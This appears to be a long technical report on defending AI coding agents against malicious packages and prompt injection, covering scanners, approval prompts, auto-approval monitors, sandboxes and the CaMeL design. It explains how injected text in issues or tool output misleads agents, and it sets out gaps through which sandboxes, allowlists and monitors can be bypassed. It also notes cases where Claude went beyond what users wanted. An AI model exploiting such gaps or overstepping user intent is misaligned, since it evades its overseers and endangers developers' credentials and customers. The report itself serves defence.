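Malware can take a long time to enter a database. *PyFEX* (2026) describes a scanner that examined 90 days of PyPI uploads from August 2025 and found 212 malicious packages that nobody had reported. By then they had 91,648 recorded downloads. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024.

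A guard can also look for suspicious features instead of known malware. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a hook of about 400 lines that checks an install command before it runs. It looks for features such as misspelled package names, very new packages, unfamiliar registries and versions with known flaws. It caught 10 of their 11 attack scenarios, including the versions with known flaws that the agents had always installed. It missed the planted error message, which named a real package.

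The hook's name and source checks wrongly flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages. That is promising, but less popular packages might produce more false alarms, and Bagmar and Saraf tested the hook on attacks they had designed themselves.

### Scanning the package itself

Scanners look for malware in a package's code by reading it or running it in isolation. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 scanners on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular, harmless packages. The table shows five of the scanners, and its last column is calculated from the published results.

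| Scanner | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Packj, reading code only | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| IntelGuard | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI, rebuilt from its published description | 44.4% | 0.7% |

Malicious packages are hard to detect because the same function can start a legitimate build script or give an attacker control of the machine. Packj flags almost any use of such functions, while GENIE requires much stronger evidence and misses more than half of the malware. IntelGuard and SocketAI both used the language model GPT-4.1 mini. IntelGuard did much better because it gave the model examples of known malware for comparison, whereas SocketAI asked it to judge from the code alone.

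GuardDog's result may overstate how well it detects malware, because the experts who confirmed which packages were malicious had used GuardDog and another scanner to find the lines worth examining. Most of the malware used install scripts, and two rules, one of them for install scripts, produced over 90 percent of GuardDog's detections. If npm 12 pushes attackers towards code that runs after installation, GuardDog may catch less.

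### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a registry scans 10,000 packages, of which 10 are malicious. The scanner catches 90 percent of the malicious packages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious packages | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 harmless packages | About 100 | About 9,890 |

Only 9 of the 109 alerts are real, so about 92 percent are false. A scanner that caught all ten malicious packages would add just one real alert. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would help the reviewers far more, because it would leave them with about 10 false alerts instead of 100.

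GuardDog's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, was 97 percent in the test, where almost half the packages were malicious. With the same error rates, its precision on these 10,000 packages would be below 4 percent. The real figure might be higher, because Guo and colleagues chose popular packages, which tend to trigger more false alarms.

The example's share of malicious packages is realistic for new uploads. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a 37-day scan of 91,949 PyPI packages that found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, or roughly one in a thousand. The scanner was tuned to a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and produced two false alerts a day. *MalGuard* (2025) reports another PyPI scan, in which 113 of 144 flagged packages were malicious. Most of the others were harmless demonstrations that used suspicious-looking functions.

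A registry's staff can handle that many alerts, but we can't tell from either scan how much malware it missed. False alerts waste time and can also discourage people from using security tools. *CHASE* cites a survey in which people who run package registries named false alerts as a major barrier to automatic scanning, and *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) warns that they lead organisations to switch security tools off.

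Skill scanners have the same problem. Yang and colleagues at Tencent built one that caught 99.7 percent of malicious skills when it used Claude Opus 4.6, but it also flagged 6.6 percent of harmless ones. With GPT-5.5, it flagged 18.7 percent of harmless ones. About 70 percent of the test cases were malicious, compared with 0.16 percent of the large collection of public skills that *SKILLLITE* cites. At that lower rate, 10,000 skills would include 16 malicious ones. If its error rates stayed the same, the Opus version would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 660 harmless skills.

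### What review found on ClawHub

Precision also depends on what a detector is looking for. It varied enormously in Li and colleagues' manual review of ClawHub skills:

| What the detector looked for | Skills flagged | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command in the install instructions that downloads a script and runs it immediately | 202 | 192 | 95.0% |
| A package with a known flaw that the skill actually loads | 1,419 | 627 | 44.2% |
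| A script that prints a credential | 433 | 22 | 5.1% |

Install commands have a distinctive form, and matches under an installation heading are almost always real instructions. Elsewhere in SKILL.md, fewer than half of the matches were real instructions. A skill's package list shows which dependencies it declares, but not which ones it loads. The credential detector often flagged a server address, a masked password or the name of a credential as a secret.

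That detector also missed most of the real leaks. It looked for evidence of a credential within a few lines of the print command. Li and colleagues sampled 100 of the 2,075 skills where it had found none, and six leaked a secret, so they estimated about 125 further leaks among all 2,075. In five of the six, the script read the secret in a different function or file from the print command, so searching more lines around the command wouldn't have helped.

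A language model could reduce the manual work, but it would miss some real leaks. When Li and colleagues used one to judge the 433 credential alerts, its precision was 81 to 89 percent, but it missed five or six of the 22 leaks.

### When a person approves each command

A developer could notice an odd command that a scanner would miss, but users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

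Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was replacing these prompts with automatic approval. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and developers may well be more careful with their own files. But the decline over a session is harder to explain by the setting alone, and suggests that asking more often makes each answer less reliable.

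People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of its plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably about the approach rather than safety, but a developer reading a plan is likely to notice an unfamiliar registry in it.

### When a model approves each command

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automatic approval in March, and auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. A second model checks commands and other potentially risky actions before they run. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user.

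Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the model that checks the agent's actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool outputs. Instructions on a hostile web page therefore can't reach it directly, and a misled agent's explanations can't influence it. But the model also doesn't receive the outputs that would show where the agent found a package name. By default, it allows the agent to install packages already listed in the project's manifest, so it offers little protection when attackers take over one of them.

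The system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In the later experiment with testers, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Neither test shows how well it detects malicious packages, because the command to install one can look routine.

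An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 prompt injections against each of three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. But the models also resisted nearly all the attacks with auto mode off, so the test shows little about what it adds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the AI Now Institute showed in July 2026 that automatic approval in Claude Code and Codex can be made to run hostile code.

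### What can a check be asked to do?

Checks work best when a program can answer the question from reliable records. A hook can check whether a package exists, which registry it comes from and whether a malware database lists it, and can block the installation every time a check fails. Scanners work well at registries, where one analyst's decision about a package protects everyone who might install it. Developers can give approvals more attention if they are asked only about a few unusual decisions, such as adding a registry or publishing a release, instead of every command.

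None of these checks can guarantee that nothing hostile runs. If a scanner catches 90 percent of malicious packages and an attacker publishes 20, the chance that at least one gets through is about 88 percent, assuming each package independently has a 10 percent chance. Adding a second check helps less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests, because both may miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the testers had refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that automatic approval let through.

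Developers therefore have to limit the damage from a miss in advance. If a malicious package gets past every check and runs on the online shop's laptop, where a publishing token is stored, it can reach the shop's customers. In an environment that holds no credentials and can't contact arbitrary servers, the same package might only spoil the agent's current task.

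## How much does a sandbox contain?

Suppose every check has failed, and a hostile install script in the new date package is running on the online shop developer's laptop. The damage depends on which files the script can read or change, which machines it can contact, and whom it can impersonate with the credentials it finds. Without a sandbox, the script can do anything the developer's account can do.

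A sandbox enforces narrower limits, which apply regardless of why the model proposed the command. Most of the defences that Jha and colleagues reviewed depend instead on a model's judgement.

### What a sandbox shares with the host

Programs have to go through the kernel, the core of an operating system, to open a file or a network connection, so the kernel can block them. Operating-system restrictions use this to limit individual processes. On macOS, Claude Code and Codex use the built-in Seatbelt system. On Linux they use bubblewrap, which starts a command with a restricted view of the machine's files and, if required, no network access.

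A container gives programs their own files but uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, including its own kernel, on simulated hardware. A remote machine keeps the work off the laptop. The set-up effort ratings below come from Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*.

| Type | What it shares with the laptop | Effort to set up | What a kernel flaw could expose |
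|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, installed programs and any files the rules permit | Minimal to low | The laptop |
| Container | The kernel and any folders the developer shares with it | Medium to high | The machine running the container |
| Virtual machine on the laptop | The hardware and any shared folders | High | The virtual machine; reaching the laptop normally takes another flaw |
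| Remote virtual machine | Only what the developer sends it or connects to it | None for Anthropic's hosted sessions | The remote machine |

Restricting a single process adds almost no start-up time, and a container usually starts within seconds. A virtual machine has to start its own kernel, which generally takes longer, although lightweight ones such as Firecracker start faster. A new remote machine may also have to copy the project and install its dependencies.

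Stronger separation helps only if the developer keeps credentials and other sensitive files out of the sandbox. If a virtual machine shares the developer's home folder, malware like that in Nx can collect credentials from it without exploiting a kernel flaw. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything inside, including Codex's own login.

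### Why file and network limits need each other

If the developer limits only which files the install script can change, the script can still read a private key in the home folder and send it to an attacker. Anthropic explains that, by default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the project and a temporary folder but can read nearly the whole disk, including credential files. The developer has to list the files to hide.

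Network limits alone don't work either. The script could add a command to the file that the developer's terminal loads when it opens. The next terminal window would run that command outside the sandbox, with an unrestricted connection. Claude Code lets users turn off file limits while keeping network limits, but Anthropic advises this only for work that users trust not to widen its own access. A project's settings can't turn off the file limits.

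File limits also have to cover the project's own start-up files, some of which the sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex protect.

### Everything the agent starts

When an agent runs an install command, the package manager starts a shell, and the shell starts the install script. Operating-system restrictions pass from each process to the processes it starts, so restrictions on the package manager also apply to the script. OpenAI's *Sandbox* confirms that Git, package managers and test runners inherit Codex's limits.

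Local MCP servers can run outside the sandbox that restricts shell commands, because the harness starts them itself. In Claude Code, local MCP servers and command hooks run with the user's full access even when the sandbox is on. Suppose the shop's agent uses a local server that can read any file on the laptop. A misled model can't open the publishing token with a sandboxed shell command, but it may be able to get the token through the server. A malicious server can read the token without the model's involvement.

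Putting the whole harness behind the boundary closes this gap. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program still in research preview, applies the same kind of restrictions to all of Claude Code, including its hooks and local servers. Containers and virtual machines can also enclose the whole harness. A remote MCP server remains outside in every case, so its login and permissions need separate limits.

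Some exceptions effectively remove the sandbox. Docker, a program for running containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so developers may exclude its commands from it. An excluded command runs with full access. If it reads its instructions from a project file, the agent can change what it does by editing that file first. Access to Docker's control socket, which programs use to send Docker commands, has much the same effect, because Docker can start a container that reaches the host's files.

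### What a network allowlist lets out

A network allowlist lists the servers that code may contact. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox cannot reach the internet directly, so they send requests to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested hostname against the list and forwards or refuses the connection. The proxy also refuses hostnames that point back to the laptop or to a cloud machine's metadata service, which can provide credentials.

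By default, this proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish a package download from an upload to the same server, and registries and code hosts accept both. The Nx malware uploaded what it found to GitHub using the victim's token, and malware could also include a login for the attacker's own account. An agent that needs GitHub to fetch dependencies may be able to send private code there too. Anthropic warns of this risk. It also warns that code may be able to reach unlisted servers because the proxy relies on the hostname the program gives it.

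The preset allowlists are broad. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* describes a default allowlist that includes npm, PyPI, GitHub and every address under Amazon's main cloud domain, where anyone, including an attacker, can rent storage. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* also includes GitHub and the main registries in its optional "Common dependencies" list. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* warns that researchers have demonstrated ways to steal data through domains on that list, and that these methods still work. PromptArmor sells security services, but its warning is consistent with how broad the list is.

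A company can replace public registries with an internal copy that only serves downloads, so the agent can install approved packages but not publish anything. Codex's cloud service can also restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally fetch information rather than submit it. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still carry data in its address. The restriction is much more useful with a short allowlist, because the attacker is unlikely to control a server on it.

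### Installing first, then disconnecting

Agents often need the internet mainly to install dependencies. Codex's cloud service therefore gives full internet access to a setup script that installs packages, then runs the agent offline unless the user has enabled access. If a malicious package runs its code only when a test imports it, that code runs offline and can't send anything out.

An install script runs earlier, while the connection is open. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, secrets are available only to setup scripts, and the service removes them before the agent starts. This protects them from a misled agent, but a hostile install script could still read them and send them out during setup. Ordinary environment variables stay available for the whole task, so a token stored as one is exposed to the agent as well.

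Anthropic's cloud sessions use nearly the reverse order. The setup script runs before the session receives its environment variables or can use stored network secrets, so a hostile install script has access to neither at that point. However, it can leave code on the disk that runs later, when the variables are present.

A safer sequence is to download the packages with install scripts turned off, disconnect from the network, and then run only the scripts that the project has approved. Setup needs at most a credential that can download private packages but not publish any. However, some legitimate scripts download compiled files and would fail offline, so the project would have to obtain those files in advance.

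Two phases also suit some tasks better than others. In the failing-test task, the agent discovers only after setup that it needs a newer date package. It can change the project's list of dependencies, but someone has to run setup again before it can test the new version. A download-only registry avoids this interruption, but the new install script then runs while some network access remains.

### Credentials that code can use but not copy

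A sandboxed agent may still need a token to fetch private code or call a paid service. If the agent holds the token, hostile code in the sandbox can copy it and use it elsewhere. A credential proxy keeps the real token outside the sandbox. Code inside sends a request with a placeholder or no credential, and the proxy adds the real token if the destination is approved.

Anthropic's cloud sessions handle GitHub logins this way. The proxy serves API requests only for repositories attached to the session, and it rejects pushes that delete a branch or add a tag. But it doesn't limit which branches a push can update. Hostile code in the session never sees the developer's token, but it could still use the developer's authority to change the shop's main branch unless GitHub's branch protection stops it.

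Proxying a credential prevents malicious code from stealing the token but not from misusing it. While the code runs, it can make any request that the proxy and the service allow, which might include reading private repositories, changing code or running up a bill.

On a laptop, Claude Code can replace a token with a placeholder through an experimental feature that lets its proxy read encrypted requests. If a developer masks an npm publishing token this way and allows connections to npm, a malicious install script can't copy the real token. But it can try to publish an infected package using the placeholder, and the proxy will supply the real token. It is better to leave the publishing token out of the environment, since installing a public package doesn't require one. Anthropic's cloud service avoids this problem by never attaching its stored network secrets to requests for npm, PyPI and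 several other public registries.

A token that expires after an hour is useless to an attacker who copies it and returns the next day, but it offers little protection from a worm that acts within seconds, as Miasma did. A token should therefore have few permissions as well as a short lifetime.

### Environments meant to be thrown away

Anthropic's cloud sessions are one way to get a clean environment for each task. Each session starts with a fresh virtual machine and a new copy of the repository, and it cannot access the settings on the developer's laptop.

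The virtual machine is fresh only when a session starts, though. If the session is idle for a few minutes, the machine pauses with all its files saved, and the developer's next message restores them. Malware that arrives on Monday can therefore still be there on Friday if the developer returns to the same session every day.

If the setup script installs a malicious package, later sessions can start with that package already on the machine. To save time, Anthropic takes a snapshot of the disk after the setup script finishes, if setup took less than about five minutes, and starts new sessions from it for about seven days. Editing the setup script or the list of allowed hosts triggers a rebuild, but the rebuild must use a clean version of the package.

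Deleting the environment gives the next task a cleaner start, but it can't recover stolen data or undo a push to GitHub. The developer still has to replace any credential that the malware could have copied.

### Product defaults in 2026

The defaults differ as much between one company's products as between companies. The Claude Code entries below describe settings from October and November 2026. The Codex entries describe settings from May to July, and the entries for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent describe settings mainly from August, so some may have changed since.

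| Product | Boundary by default | Network while the agent works | Credentials | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a laptop | None; the user can turn on a sandbox | Unrestricted without the sandbox; with it, new hosts normally need approval | Readable unless the user hides or masks them | Local MCP servers and hooks stay outside the built-in sandbox |
| Codex on a laptop | Operating-system sandbox; writes limited to the workspace | Off for commands | Rules can hide secret files | MCP servers need their own limits |
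| Claude Code cloud sessions | Fresh virtual machine | Broad allowlist | Proxy holds the GitHub login; environment variables are readable | Hostile code can send data to permitted services |
| Codex cloud | Isolated container | Off after setup | Secrets removed after setup; environment variables remain | Install scripts in setup have internet access and secrets |
| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's remote build environment with a firewall | Allowlist that includes package sources | Can change only the repository of its assigned task | Firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps |

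For everyday work on a laptop, Codex has the safer defaults because its file and network limits are already on. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't support native Windows. On supported systems, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing, unless the user has set it to stop instead. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the sandbox also allows connections to unlisted hosts unless the user or an administrator has locked the list.

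Users can further narrow Codex's file and network access with the profiles described in OpenAI's *Permissions*. Each profile combines file and network rules under one name, so a team can use the same limits for every project of a certain type.

GitHub's *Customizing or disabling the firewall for Copilot coding agent* describes a firewall allowlist that is on by default and includes hosts for downloading dependencies. GitHub acknowledges in *Customize the firewall* that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall. It covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, so a setup step that installs packages isn't covered. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says the agent opens one proposed change per task, which gives a person something definite to review.

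Since April 2026, companies have been able to configure this firewall for all their repositories at once. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that administrators can also stop individual repositories from adding hosts. Unless administrators change the defaults, each repository still uses its own settings.

### Fewer prompts, but how many fewer attacks?

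A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts because a harness can run routine commands inside it without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* gives this as a reason to build one. OpenAI argues that its sandbox reduces approval fatigue but gives no figure. Testers refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on, so fewer prompts may make the remaining ones more useful.

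Fewer prompts don't show that fewer attacks succeed. The case for sandboxes rests mainly on how operating systems enforce their limits, and there is little experimental evidence of how much harm they prevent. Yang, Fu and colleagues partly credited a restrictive sandbox for the lack of confirmed harm in their test of malicious skills, but they didn't repeat the test without the sandbox.

A useful experiment would run the same harmless imitation of malware under different sandbox settings and record what it could read, change and send. It should also count how many ordinary tasks fail and how often developers turn the restrictions off, because a strict sandbox offers little protection if developers disable it when installations fail.

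### The failing test with a hostile install script

In the failing-test task, if the package manager allows the date package's install script to run, the script tries to steal the developer's npm publishing token from the home folder. It also tries to infect the shop's package and install a program that runs whenever the laptop starts.

"File limits only" means the script can write only to the project and a temporary folder but can read other files, as with Claude Code's default file rules. In the last column, the sandbox also hides credential files, removes secrets from environment variables, and permits connections only to a company registry that serves downloads.

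| What the script tries to do | No sandbox | File limits only | File, network and credential limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the publishing token | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Send the token or the shop's code to an attacker's server | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Publish an infected version of the shop's package | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Install a program that starts with the laptop | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
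| Change the shop's source code | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

If the sandbox only limits file access, the developer doesn't have to clean up the laptop, but the attacker still gets the token and can reach the shop's customers. Hiding the token would help, but the script could still send out the project's code over an open connection. Even with all the limits in place, the script can damage the current task, and its changes to the source code may leave the sandbox as part of the agent's work.

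These results assume that the command stays inside the sandbox. If the script can't reach its server, the installation may fail, and Claude Code reports the blocked connection to the model. The model can then request to run the same command outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the developer normally sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed". But if the developer already has a rule allowing the install command, that rule also approves the retry without a prompt, and the script runs again with the developer's full access. Claude Code's strict sandbox mode turns off these retries, so the developer has to deal with the failed installation.

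## Can an agent read hostile text without obeying it?

A sandbox limits what a misled agent can do, but it doesn't stop hostile text from misleading the agent. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in tool output, or design the system so that such text can't determine which action the agent takes. Training makes successful attacks rarer. A good design rules out some attacks completely, even when the text fools a model, but it makes some legitimate work harder.

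### Training a model to resist

To train for resistance, developers attack a model and then train it to withstand the attacks that worked. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built for this purpose, so that it can find and fix weaknesses before releasing a model widely.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it better at resisting them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers used two attack tools on a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks. The most successful new attack hijacked 19 tasks with the model trained on the larger collection and 11 with the other. The test was small and the researchers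 had picked tasks with known weaknesses, but the model trained on the larger collection also did worse in two of their three other comparisons. They think the tools often reworded a trick that had already worked, so the model saw few distinct techniques.

Their own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded in less than 0.5 percent of attempts on average, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded against up to 10 percent of the 40 weak spots.

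### How well do 2026 models resist?

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The July figures below come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The later figures come from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

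| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | July 2026 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Late 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Late 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia, open) | 94.3% | Late 2026 |

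The two sets of figures may not be comparable, because the changelog of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to a version 2.0 of the injection test.

OpenAI's own tests show that the route of an attack matters. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of attacks that arrived directly through the chat, but on an average of 3.77 percent of those hidden in content that an agent processes, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's figure for the newer GPT-6 Sol is 97.13 percent resistance to indirect attacks, which implies a failure rate of 2.87 percent (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026).

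An attack's chance of success also depends on the agent's working environment. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

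Opus 5 did much better in a browser, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But if the scenarios were an independent sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider in long business tasks. PromptArmor also calls it the only known benchmark to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's 2.5 percent attack success rate against that model contradicts this. Neither company found a model that resists every attack.

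### Many attempts at a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Opus 5 failed on 0.2 percent of single attempts in Gray Swan's test. At that rate, the formula gives 3 percent after 15 attempts, 18 percent after 100 and 86 percent after 1,000.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula overstates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying one target. For Opus 5, it predicts a 3 percent success rate after 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0 percent. The gap is much wider for Opus 4.5, an older model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the model failed on 4.7 percent of single attempts, 33.6 percent of series of ten and 63 percent of series of 100. The formula predicts 38 percent for series of ten and 99 percent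 for series of 100. A likely reason is that some tasks are vulnerable and others are not, so more attempts at a resistant task add little.

An attacker who spreads the same text widely can succeed even if few agents obey it. If 1,000 agents read a planted comment and an average of 0.2 percent of them obey it, the attacker can expect two successes. That average holds even if the agents' responses aren't independent, although the successes may then come in clusters. Two may be enough, since a single maintainer's publishing token can let the attacker reach everyone who uses a package.

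Benchmark rates also depend on which attacks are tested. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, and coding agents read a lot of code-like text.

### A reader without tools

Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* says that no detector catches every injection attempt, so fixed rules outside the model restrict the addresses Gemini can open or send data to. These rules work the same way whether or not the model is following injected instructions. Simon Willison's two-model design, proposed in 2023, goes further by limiting which model reads outside text.

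*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design with the example of a user who asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a colleague a summary. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never sees the notes. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. The surrounding software stores the summary and passes it to the email tool without showing it to the privileged model.

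If the notes contain an instruction to forward the company's contracts, the quarantined model may try to follow it but can't carry it out. It can still write a false summary. And if the colleague's address comes from the notes, an attacker could change it so that the privileged model sends the intended kind of message, but to the wrong person.

### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which adds rules about data to the two-model design. In an example from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a user wants to remind Bob of a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a team's chat channel.

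The privileged model reads only the trusted request and turns it into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, the plan looks like this:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the plan. It fetches the messages and labels them with their source and who may read them. In the second line, the quarantined model extracts an address, and the interpreter labels it as derived from the untrusted messages. Labels carry over to anything the program computes from labelled data.

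Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their labels against a rule. One rule might forbid sending a message to an address that came from an untrusted source. A hostile chat message can't add a fourth line to the plan, because the privileged model finished writing the plan before anything read the channel. The message could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, but the rule would stop the third line from running.

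The rule also stops the plan when nobody is attacking, because Bob's real address comes from the channel too. To send the reminder, the plan would have to get the address from the user or another trusted source, such as the company's directory. Many of CaMeL's drawbacks come from tasks like this, which depend on a fact that only an untrusted source provides.

The labels matter because blocking hostile instructions isn't enough. Choi and colleagues got forged data past most defences against such instructions, and they argue that future defences should also separate trusted from untrusted data.

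### Results with several agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL and 0.2 percent when every agent used it. They ran CaMeL without any rules on tool calls, so the drop reflects only the protection from fixing the plan in advance.

They also built an attack that succeeded. A user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants, and the applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the one that coordinated the work both kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. That agent planned an extra step and emailed the data. A rule restricting email recipients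 might have prevented this.

The researchers' successor system, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, so a receiving agent's planner never reads the data. Attack success fell to 0.0 percent. The agents completed fewer tasks, but the drop was smaller with more capable models and modest with the strongest.

Another limitation of CaMeL is that it checks a rule only when the plan reaches the relevant action. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines every path through the plan before any tool runs. For example, a security team may require approval before anyone isolates a computer from the network. If a path lacks that approval, CaMeLoT returns it to the planner for repair. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. It leaves rules about actual values to CaMeL.

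### Issue triage without a shell

Cline's triage job gave shell access to a model that read strangers' bug reports. Suppose the online shop also wants automatic triage, but only needs each new issue sorted into "bug", "feature", "question" or "unclear".

A reader model receives the title and text of the issue. It has no tools and runs in a step without credentials for the repository. Its answer must be exactly one of the four labels, and an ordinary program replaces anything else with "unclear". Separate code then applies the label, using the issue number that GitHub supplied rather than one from the text. The code's credential may permit other changes to issues, but the code makes only this request.

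If a title contains an instruction to install a helper package, as Khan's did, the model reading it can't comply because it has no tool for installing packages. At worst, it can choose the wrong label.

| Part of the job | What decides it | What a hostile issue can change |
|---|---|---|
| The label | The reader model | Which of the four it is |
| The issue that receives it | GitHub's record of the event | Nothing |
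| The change made | Fixed code | Nothing |
| What happens afterwards | People and other jobs that use the label | Anything that depends on the label |

The last row needs the most care. An attacker could get a serious security report labelled "question", so that nobody reads it for a week. If the label "bug" starts a coding agent that reads the full issue and has a shell, the original weakness returns as soon as an attacker gets that label. CaMeL has the same limit, since untrusted data can influence which of a plan's branches runs, though it can't create a new one. The project must therefore make all four outcomes safe for a stranger to trigger.

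The fixed list also matters because a one-sentence summary could repeat a hostile instruction, which the next agent might obey. This job does much less than Cline's, which could search the web and edit files. If a project also wants draft replies to bug reports, a person needs to read the drafts before they go out.

### Why coding is harder

Sorting issues suits a fixed plan because the possible outcomes are known in advance. In the failing-test task, the agent has to read the error to learn which file to change, then read that file to write the change. The planner therefore can't write the fix without reading both, which again lets whoever wrote them influence the plan.

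Labels don't help much in an ordinary agent loop. Everything the agent has read is in one prompt, so every later tool call may depend on the least trustworthy text in it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal analysis of how data influences agents, explains that an ordinary tool-calling agent could never satisfy an email tool that requires a trusted subject and body.

A more flexible planning language would solve only part of the problem, because even a very flexible plan can't include the right correction for an error that nobody has read yet. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), CaMeL's plans can't define their own functions. It proposes letting agents write full Scala programs instead, which a compiler checks before they run.

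A quarantined model could read the error and the files, then return a code change. The planner wouldn't need to read the change, but the tests would have to run it, so the system would have to treat it as untrusted, run it without credentials and have a person review it before it reaches the shop's main branch.

A harness could also let the agent read and edit freely but apply strict rules to a few consequential actions. For example, it could allow a package installation only if the package's name appears in the user's request or the project's manifest. In the failing-test task, this rule would allow the newer date package, because the shop already depends on it, but block an unfamiliar package named in a comment. The harness would have to check the manifest as it stood when the session began, because a misled agent could otherwise add a package's name to the manifest before installing it.

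### Hostile code and permitted actions

That rule would also have allowed the hijacked version of Axios in any project that already used the library. CaMeL has the same gap. Its interpreter can check the request to install a package, but not what the install script then does, because the script runs without the model and makes no tool calls. Only limits on the process, such as a sandbox, still restrict the script.

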